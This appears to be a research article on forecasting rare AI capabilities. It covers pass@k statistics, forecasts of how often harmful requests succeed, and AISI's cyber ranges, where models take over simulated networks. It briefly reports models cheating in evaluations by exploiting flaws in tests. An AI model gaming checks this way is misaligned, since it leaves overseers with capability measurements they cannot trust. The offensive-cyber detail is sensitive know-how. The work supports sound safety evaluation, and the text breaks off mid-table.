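An evaluator who has made $b$ attempts at a task, with $s$ successes, can estimate pass@k without bias as

$$1 - \binom{b-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{b}{k}$$

which is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain a success. One success in 100 attempts gives a pass@10 of 10%. But the formula works only up to $k = b$, and an attacker may make far more attempts than the evaluator.

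Going further requires knowing how success rates vary between tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the average does not reveal this. Suppose a model averages 1% on a set of 100 tasks. If it has a 1% chance on every task, then 100 attempts at each will solve about 63 of them. If it always solves one task and never the others, 100 attempts at each will still solve only one.

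The spread also determines the shape of the curve. On any one task, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail shrinks exponentially with $k$. Yet in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the negative logarithm of the average success rate over 128 mathematics problems fell only as a power law in $k$. This happened because a long tail of very hard problems dominates the average once the model has solved the rest.

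Researchers had usually extrapolated pass@k by fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, but Kazdan and colleagues found that this often predicted success rates above 100%. They instead assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit it to the counts of successes and failures, then calculate the average pass@k it implies. They also use more of their attempts on hard problems by always choosing the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by the fewest attempts. Their predictions were closer than those of the older methods on problems from mathematics, programming contests and a set of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the ground truth. The choice of problems helped in simulations, but they could not isolate how much of the gain came from it. With 10,000 attempts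 per problem, they also could not check success rates below about 0.01%.

### Predicting rare behaviour across many queries

A deployed model receives a huge number of different requests, and some are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of requests to predict the worst behaviour that a much larger number would produce. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour being tested for. This probability can be above zero even if the model refused every time the evaluator made the request.

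Their method borrows from extreme-value statistics, which describes the largest values in a sample. They take the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, assume that the tail of the distribution has a particular shape known as a Gumbel tail, and fit a line. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, the fitted line amounts to

$$-\log Q(n) = C n^{-\gamma}$$

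with constants $C$ and $\gamma$. Suppose that one query in 100 exceeds a probability of one in a million, and one in 1,000 exceeds one in 10,000. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third. If it falls by a third with each further factor of ten, one query in 10,000 will exceed 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will exceed 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models, with queries that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method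 that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also gave false reassurance more often, underestimating the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the Gumbel method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

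The method forecasts what one finished model will do over more queries, whereas PassUntil forecasts what a larger model will do. The method is most useful for judging whether a model's refusals will hold up after release. It assumes that future queries resemble those in the sample, but people trying to misuse a model will change their queries when the first ones fail.

### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators usually run every task the same number of times, which wastes attempts on tasks whose results are already clear. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that stops testing early, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026). As results arrive, the tool calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default). It stops once the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage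 points, or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine test settings, this saved 57% to 97% of the planned attempts, with little change in the scores.

The stopping rule is risky when the success rate is near zero, because a run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. Pilditch tested this safeguard on simulated data with a true rate of 0.65%. The tool stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8% with it.

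That result is encouraging but narrow. The simulation switched the safeguard on at success rates below 10%, rather than the default 1%, and none of the nine settings behind the published savings had a rate low enough to trigger it. To keep the calculation stable, the statistical model for a group of tasks also can't represent a success rate below about 0.25% on any task. So optstop suits moderate success rates and can free up computation for measuring rare ones, but it can't replace PassUntil at one success in 10,000. For rates that low, an evaluator who needs 2,995 straight failures to rule out a rate of 0.1% can use a simpler rule and stop at the first success, because the run can no longer be all failures.

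### Cost, checkers and shared causes of failure

PassUntil's 100,000 tries are affordable when each answer is as short as a film title. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations of the most advanced models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and Pilditch notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. At $200 an attempt, 2,995 attempts at one task would cost about $600,000. If a developer can afford only 30 attempts and none succeed, the upper bound on the success rate is 9.5%. The developer could afford more attempts by giving each one fewer tokens, but that might lower the success rate they are trying to measure.

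Scoring thousands of attempts also requires an automatic checker, and its errors limit how low a success rate can be measured. If it wrongly passes one failure in 1,000 and the true success rate is one in 10,000, about ten of every eleven recorded successes are false. Models can cause such errors by exploiting flaws in a test, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Recorded successes are rare, so people can read the transcript of each one. They can't read thousands of recorded failures, so they may miss real successes that the checker rejected.

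All these calculations also need an assumption about how attempts relate to one another. The pass@k formula assumes that each attempt starts from scratch, but an attacker's agent may keep its progress from earlier attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published test that split a task into four stages. A Gemini model attempted each stage ten times from a prepared starting point and failed all forty times. If a failure at any stage always sends the model back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the task is at most 1% over up to 185 stage attempts. If the model keeps every stage it has passed, the same bound holds for only 10 stage attempts.

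Even these guarantees fail if the attempts share a hidden cause of failure. A missing tool or a blocked network connection can make 1,000 attempts fail, and the results will look the same as if the model lacked the capability. An evaluator should confirm that someone can complete the task in the same environment before trusting a result of zero successes.

Repeating attempts with the same prompt may not reveal that the prompt was badly chosen. Suppose an evaluator tries ten combinations of prompt and tools, 100 times each, and every attempt fails. If the combination determines whether the model can succeed, the evaluator has only ten independent observations, and the model might still succeed under as many as 26% of the combinations an attacker could choose. If the evaluator instead drew a new combination at random for each of the 1,000 attempts and all of them failed, the upper bound on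 the average success rate would be 0.3%.

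## Credit for partial progress in long tasks

Few evaluators can run thousands of attempts at a long task, so they try to learn more from each failure. One way is to divide the task into checkpoints and count how many the model passes. If evaluators measure only end-to-end completion, which requires finishing every step in one attempt, a model that gets halfway through a simulated break-in scores zero, and so does one that never gets past the first computer. With partial credit, the first model scores 50% and the second scores close to zero.

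### How AISI scores its simulated networks

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts placed the weaknesses in a fixed sequence. The model starts with access to the network and works without help, within a token limit. AISI records how many steps the model has completed at each level of token use, then averages over several runs. A second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and focuses on industrial control systems.

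In March 2026, Folkerts and colleagues at AISI published results for seven models on both ranges, with limits of 10 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. At the lower limit, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run reached 22 steps, and no model finished.

The first completions came a month later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this newer Anthropic model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

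| Model | Date | Token limit | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed rose substantially in the eighteen months between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6, but an evaluator who recorded only full completions would have seen no change. The table mixes two token limits, however. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens added about six steps, as much as replacing it with Mythos Preview at the higher limit. A trend drawn from the first row to the last would therefore combine the effect of the higher limit with progress between models.

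Completions rose quickly after April. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 in AISI's first test, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By August, Epoch AI was describing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as able to consistently take over AISI's simulated company network.

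These completion rates are imprecise. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The difference between 3 and 6 completions could easily be luck, since two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of such comparisons.

### A chain of equally hard steps

A simple model shows why the average rises before completions do. Suppose that a task has 32 steps, that the model must complete them in order, and that it completes each step it reaches with probability $p$. The chance of finishing the task is

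$$p^{32}$$

which is the exact-match formula for an answer of 32 tokens. The chance of completing at least $k$ steps is $p^k$, and adding these chances together gives the average number of steps completed:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.001% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
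| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

If a model's success rate at each step of a long task improves from 80% to 90%, the average number of steps it completes more than doubles. Yet at 90%, there would still be about a 70% chance that none of ten runs finishes the task. The average is noisy because one run can end at the second step and the next can reach the last. At 90% per step, the average of ten runs would typically be off by two or three steps, which is precise enough to detect large improvements but not small ones.

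AISI's results fit this chain only loosely. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at the higher limit, which corresponds to a success rate of 95.3% per step. At that rate, the chain predicts full completion in 22% of attempts, or about two of Opus 4.6's ten. It completed none, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which corresponds to 97.6% per step and full completion in 46% of attempts. It completed 3 in 10, a shortfall that chance could easily explain.

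Both models completed the range less often than the chain predicts, which would be expected if later steps are harder than earlier ones. The March study also suggests that later steps are harder, because none of its runs got past step 22, whereas the chain predicts that a model averaging 16 steps would do so in a third of its runs.

### Turning a step score into a forecast

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, years earlier than a straight-line forecast from the step scores would have predicted in February. At the 10-million-token limit, the average had risen by 8.1 steps in eighteen months. A straight line through the two results reaches all 32 steps about four years later, in 2030.

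The chain helps explain why a straight line is a poor choice. When $p$ is well below 1, the average number of steps completed is close to $p/(1-p)$, so halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles it. As reliability improves steadily, the step score therefore accelerates, then flattens near the end of the task.

A better forecast would first convert the average number of steps completed into a failure rate per step. GPT-4o's average of 1.7 steps corresponds to a failure rate of 37%, and Opus 4.6's average of 9.8 corresponds to 8.8%, so the rate had halved about every nine months. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6's failure rate was 4.7%. A model needs a rate of 2.1% to complete half of its attempts. At the same pace, models would reach that rate in ten more months, around December 2026.

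This forecast is much closer than 2030, but it was still about seven months late, since the later Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also rests on only two models and assumes that the pace measured with 10 million tokens holds with 100 million. The step score did give a warning, because a model was averaging half the steps by February. But a developer who assumed that half the time available also remained would have greatly overestimated how long they had.

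### When the same average means different things

The conversion from steps to completions depends on the steps being equally hard. Suppose the first ten steps of a 32-step task are easy, with a success rate of 99% each, and the other 22 have a success rate of 70% each. A model will complete 11.6 steps on average, over a third of the task, but will finish it only about once in 2,800 attempts. If all the steps were equally hard, a model with the same average would finish about once in 11 attempts. An evaluator who assumed equal difficulty would therefore raise a false alarm. Weighting each step by the time a human expert needs for it would reduce the problem, though a step that takes people a long time is not always hard for a model.

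A single very hard step is a bigger problem. A model that can complete every step of a 32-step task except the seventeenth will stop after 16 steps in every run. If its chance of completing the seventeenth step then grows a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, its average score rises by only 0.16 of a step. Once a later model masters that step, the score doubles to 32 and the completion rate goes from zero to 100%. Partial credit gives no more warning here than an all-or-nothing metric, because all the progress happens within one step.

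AISI's results include stalls that look like this. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then, on average, got stuck. AISI cautions that the cause can't be determined from such a curve. The model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because training on one missing skill might fix the first problem but not the second.

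The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, a range meant to test skill with industrial systems, but AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. The low score was therefore little evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems, and it could not support reassurance about attacks on factories. The checkpoint that AISI tested in May finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

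One remedy is to test each stage from a prepared starting point, as in the four-stage test that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed. A model can then attempt the steps after the seventeenth even if it could not have got past that step alone. If a task has four stages and the model passes them 50%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the time, its chance of completing all four is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.004$$

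An evaluator would need 250 full attempts on average to see one completion, but ten attempts at the hardest stage alone have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Starting the model at each stage separately also shows which stage limits it, so the evaluator can track that stage across successive models.

Multiplying the stage results can give too high an estimate, because a prepared start is tidier than the state a model reaches on its own. A model that has worked for hours may have made mistakes, used up much of its token limit or forgotten something it found earlier. Sinha and colleagues found, using running sums, that mistakes in a model's history can cause new ones. Multiplying can also give too low an estimate, if the model would have learned something useful in earlier stages. Evaluators still need to run a few full attempts to check how well the stage results predict success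 on the whole task.

### Routes that the designers did not expect

A checklist of steps describes one way to complete a task. If a model finds another way, the number of steps it completes can overstate or understate its progress. For example, a model might skip twenty of 32 steps and still reach the goal, and a rule that gives a point for each listed step would score that complete success as 12 out of 32. The evaluator can easily catch this error by also recording whether the model reached the goal. It is harder to notice when a model follows an unlisted route and fails just before the end. That model may get no credit, and the next model's success will then look like a sudden jump in capability.

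Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving credit for results instead of actions. For example, a model could get credit for controlling a particular server, however it gained control. AISI marks such milestones on its charts for The Last Ones, alongside the individual steps. But this approach helps only if every plausible route passes through the milestones, and if there are few of them, the score moves in large jumps again.

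Points can also reward behaviour that would fail in practice. The Last Ones has no security staff, and a model loses no points for setting off alarms. Suppose that on a real network each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that the defenders would notice and expel the intruder. A model that completes every step in the simulation would then finish only 19% of real attacks. The calculation is the same as for the chain with $p$ at 95%, except that the defenders cause the failures. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, and that it could not tell from its results whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

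### Starting lower, with single skills

A weak model may score zero even on the first steps of a range. To see progress at that level, evaluators test precursor skills, the simpler abilities that a full attack would draw on. AISI has 96 "narrow cyber tasks" for this purpose. Each is self-contained and tests a skill such as finding a weakness in a program or analysing how software works. Many are set up like a capture-the-flag contest, where the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text, so scoring is automatic.

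AISI sorts the tasks into four levels. The lowest suits someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security. The second, apprentice, is for people with one to three years of experience, and the third, practitioner, is for those with three to ten. The highest usually requires more than ten years. As models improve, they start to succeed on one level while still failing on the next, so at least one level usually has scores between zero and 100%.

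Results at these levels showed progress well before any model finished a range. AISI reports that in early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, and that none could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert tasks. The first successes on expert tasks therefore came up to twelve months before the first completion of The Last Ones. That lead time is useful, although nobody could have known in 2025 how long it would be.

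Success on separate skills can overstate how well a model can combine them. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, but on The Last Ones range it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Still, both models did worse on the long task than their separate skills suggested, as one would expect if long attacks also require planning and persistence.

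Averaging the skill scores hides this problem. If an attack needs six skills and a model has perfect scores on five and zero on the sixth, its average is 83% but its chance of completing the attack is zero. An evaluator would do better to report each skill separately and watch the weakest, provided the list includes every skill the attack needs. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that current tests cover only the most basic fundamentals and are very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells AI-run security testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but AISI's caveats about missing defenders support part of it.

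Precursor tests also stop being useful early, because models master them first. By May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, even with a 2.5-million-token limit. AISI had kept that limit low partly so that models would still fail sometimes. After that, only harder tests could show further improvement.

### Had step scores risen before Zero Energy?

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard security practices and has automated defences. Most importantly for scoring, the designers planted no route through it.

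AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models on the Zero Energy range. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

The range was new, so nobody had past step scores from which to predict this. The completions alone also don't show whether the ability arrived suddenly. Suppose Sol had made ten attempts. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and eleven successes with one as low as 76%. On a chain of 32 equal steps, those rates correspond to 95.9% and 99.2% success per step, and the weaker model would complete 17 steps on average. But ten failures would also fit a model that never got past the first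 step. Counting milestones would distinguish these two cases, and that difference matters more for advance warning than the completions do.

By then, step scores on AISI's older range, The Last Ones, were of little use as a warning about a harder network. They had risen before any model first completed the range, but if Sol was already taking over that network consistently, its step score was close to the maximum, and a stronger model had almost no room to score higher. In April, AISI had predicted that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models.

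Another set of tests suggests that Sol was some way along. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has a suite of multi-stage scenarios called CyScenarioBench. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average score on that suite rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On single skills, Sol had little room to improve:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
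|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |

The models look similar on the first two rows alone. They differ much more on the multi-stage scenarios, though the lower result there was already above zero. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had also found that Sol reached its limits on hardened targets, long tasks and coordinating many actions. These are plausible bottlenecks for Zero Energy. Evasion barely changed, but weakness at it may not have mattered in Zero Energy, which had no security team to evade.

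These figures help explain the result, but they would have been less useful for predicting it. Nobody could tell from a score of 27% on multi-stage scenarios that the next model would double it, and nobody had established what score on Irregular's suite corresponds to success on AISI's range. The two organisations' results are also not fully consistent. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the model solved Zero Energy, which AISI described as a hardened network, every time.

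The public did get warnings before AISI published its results. In August, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests of its forthcoming Astra could not rule out a "Critical" rating, the top tier of its safety framework. For cyberattacks, that tier includes devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated Sol one tier lower. In November, about two weeks before AISI published, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating at launch, as Constantin notes. The August announcement came at least three months before AISI's results, but both warnings came too late to forecast what a future model could do, because they concerned models OpenAI had already built.

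Zero Energy's results also overstate how far the models got without help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI also said that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the contrast between zero and 100% may depend partly on when AISI stopped the runs.

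Partial credit is harder to design for future models when the range has no planted route. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before. A checklist based on earlier attacks would probably have given that work no credit. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to separate two stages, with one test that starts outside the network and another that starts from an existing foothold. The second test will show what a model can do inside the network even if it cannot break in.

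Time and cost can still show improvement after completion rates reach 100%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same completion rate, but the median successful run took 42.6 hours and $429 of computation for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

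## Using the probability of a correct answer as an early signal

All the scores so far depend on what a model produces. An evaluator who has a correct answer can also run it through the model and measure the probability the model assigns to it. This probability can rise more than a millionfold while the model still fails every attempt.

### Scoring text that someone else wrote

To score a reference answer, the evaluator feeds in the question followed by the answer and adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens:

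$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the reference answer, which has $T$ tokens. The model doesn't generate an answer, so the score doesn't depend on random sampling, and computing it takes only one pass through the text. Evaluators can divide the sum by the number of tokens to compare answers of different lengths, as in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026).

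This example uses an invented series of models to show why this score changes early. The reference answer has 20 tokens, and the second column gives the geometric mean of their probabilities.

| Model | Typical probability per token | Log-likelihood of the answer | Average attempts needed to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | −32.2 | 95 trillion |
| B | 35% | −21.0 | 1.3 billion |
| C | 55% | −12.0 | 160,000 |
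| D | 80% | −4.5 | 87 |
| E | 95% | −1.0 | 3 |

PassUntil, with its limit of about 100,000 tries, would find no correct answers from models A and B, and would find one from model C about half the time. The log-likelihood of the correct answer, however, improves at every step from A onwards. This advantage over sampling is even larger if the model always writes its most probable token, because a correct token can then rise from thousandth place to second without changing the output.

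Wei's team could not use such a rise to make a forecast, so its meaning remains an open question. Later research has explained much of why forecasting from it is difficult, at least for multiple-choice exams.

### How the wrong options spoil the forecast

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation that turns a log-likelihood into a benchmark score. The study covered five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. For each question, and for every quantity in the calculation, it measured the rank correlation between a family's scores and its training computation. This correlation equals 1 if more computation always gives a better score.

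The analysis starts with the log-likelihood of the correct option. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in every model family studied. Exponentiating the log-likelihood gives the option's probability over the whole vocabulary, relative to everything else the model could write. This doesn't change the order of the models, so the figure stays at about 90%.

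The evaluator then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

$$p^{\text{choices}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{choice}_i)}$$

After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. The correlations were even weaker for accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

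Rescaling does so much damage because it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the accuracy is 1. If it all falls on one wrong option, the accuracy is 0. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option as well.

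Here is how that can play out over three successive models, on an invented question with two options:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −4.6 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Correct option's share of the two | 67% | 40% | 57% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
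| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Brier score gets worse and then better, as the share does, because it is calculated from the shares. It smoothed out the jumps in the 2023 paper on emergent abilities because it removes the sudden switch between 0 and 1 at the end of the calculation. But rescaling has already made the shares depend on the wrong options, and the original probability can't be recovered from the Brier score. A continuous metric can therefore still be hard to predict from computation. Wu and Lo's modified Brier score has the same weakness because it also depends on the correct option's share.

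Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question. They found that correct and incorrect options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, which is encouraging. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They also calculated their correlations over complete model families and made no forecasts for unseen models. Their explanation is stronger for single questions than for whole exams, whose average accuracy Krajewski and colleagues later forecast quite well.

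A developer who uses a multiple-choice exam on a subject such as virology should keep the raw log-likelihoods of the correct answers as well as the marks. But these log-likelihoods are easier to predict partly because they don't measure whether the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which is what the exam is meant to test. In the table, model B gives the correct answer a higher log-likelihood than model A does, yet A answers correctly and B does not. If a model is merely learning what sort of word fits in the blank, every option becomes more probable, and an alert based on the correct option alone would be a false alarm.

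### Predicting accuracy in two stages

Forecasters often use log-likelihood as an intermediate step. They first predict the task loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, from training computation $C$. A typical formula is a power law with a floor:

$$L(C) = \epsilon + \frac{B}{C^{\beta}}$$

They then convert the task loss into accuracy $Q$, using either a straight line, $Q = a + bL$ with a negative $b$, or an S-shaped logistic curve:

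$$Q = q_0 + \frac{h}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $q_0$ is the accuracy from guessing, $h$ is how far accuracy can rise above that, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and $k$ sets its steepness. Krajewski and colleagues found this method less accurate than fitting accuracy directly to computation, because small errors in the predicted loss became large errors in accuracy. The choice of proxy was not the cause, since log-probability, loss and Brier score all tracked accuracy closely. For example, on a logistic curve with $q_0 = 0$, $h = 1$, $k = 10$ and $L_0 = 1$, predicting a loss of 0.96 instead of 1.00, a 4% error, raises the forecast accuracy from 50% to 60%.

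The two-stage method does have one attraction for advance warning, which is that task loss can be measured when accuracy is still zero. However, the curve from loss to accuracy has to come from somewhere. If every existing model is at the bottom of the curve, the data cannot show how high it goes. Take two logistic curves, both with $k = 10$ and no guessing:

| Task loss | Accuracy if the ceiling is 100% and the midpoint 1.0 | Accuracy if the ceiling is 37% and the midpoint 1.1 |
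|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1.4 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1.2 | 12% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 35% |

No practical test could distinguish these curves using only models with a loss of 1.4 or more. So a developer could forecast the next model's loss perfectly and still not know whether it would succeed on a third of the hacking tasks or nearly all of them. Some researchers go further and argue that accuracy starts to improve only once loss falls below a threshold.

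Direct fitting doesn't solve this, because it too needs accuracies above chance. Both methods also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4, a collection of web text, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, scores on general questions still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A law fitted to one mixture would be little help in predicting a hacking skill that models gain because the developer added security write-ups to the next one. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to pretrained models, so it doesn't cover the effects of reinforcement learning either.

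A developer that borrows the loss-to-accuracy curve from another company's stronger models may get poor predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that logistic curves had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of the models they were fitted to.

Those researchers replaced the formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, which learned from 144 past training runs how accuracy usually develops. The models in those runs had 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, NeuNeu receives the accuracies from the first fifth of training and the model's probabilities on 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It takes each token's probability rather than an average because two models can have the same average loss for different reasons. For instance, one might be mediocre on everything, while the other is excellent on prose and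 poor on code.

Over 66 tasks, NeuNeu's forecasts of accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though only the curves received the true future loss. NeuNeu also gives a range with each forecast, and ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. A developer deciding whether to halt a run would find a well-calibrated range more useful than a slightly better point forecast.

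Much of NeuNeu's advantage, though, came from the early accuracies rather than the token probabilities. On ARC Challenge, the logistic curve was off by 3.2 points, compared with 1.6 for a version of NeuNeu given only past accuracies and 1.4 for the full version. If a model scores zero on a dangerous task throughout the first fifth of training, past accuracies carry almost no information. Hu, Pan and colleagues also forecast the rest of a single run, whereas a developer planning safeguards usually needs a forecast for a model whose training has not begun.

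Even the best methods work only on tasks that scale reliably, which may be a minority. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study led by Lourie that found that as few as 39% of tasks do. On the others, performance may jump, get worse with scale, or get worse and then recover. The paper adds that well-chosen metrics reduce this irregularity but don't eliminate it.

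Forecasting the loss also requires tuning the small models well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of larger ones, up to 268 million. They could see no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 training configurations (learning rates and similar settings) at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. A developer that tunes its small models carelessly may therefore wrongly conclude that an ability is unpredictable.

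### Following an expert's solution

Most of this research uses easier tasks than the ones that worry safety teams. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, May 2026) tries a related method on hard reasoning problems, including olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and graduate-level science. The method is based on the idea that a model that cannot solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps once it sees them in context.

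They fed each model a full written solution and recorded ten statistics at every token. One was the log-likelihood of the expert's token. Others included whether that token was among the model's top five and how widely the model spread its probability. They then averaged each statistic in eight ways:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the statistic at token $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight. The weights matter because most of a solution is routine. In a proof, nearly any model can predict the word "therefore", but the name of the right theorem separates strong models from weak ones. One weighting therefore favours rare tokens, and another favours tokens where the model is uncertain.

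Patel and colleagues used 80 proxy metrics to rank 18 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. They chose or trained each proxy on four benchmarks where they knew the models' scores, then tested its ranking on the other two.

| Basis for the ranking | Average rank correlation with real scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
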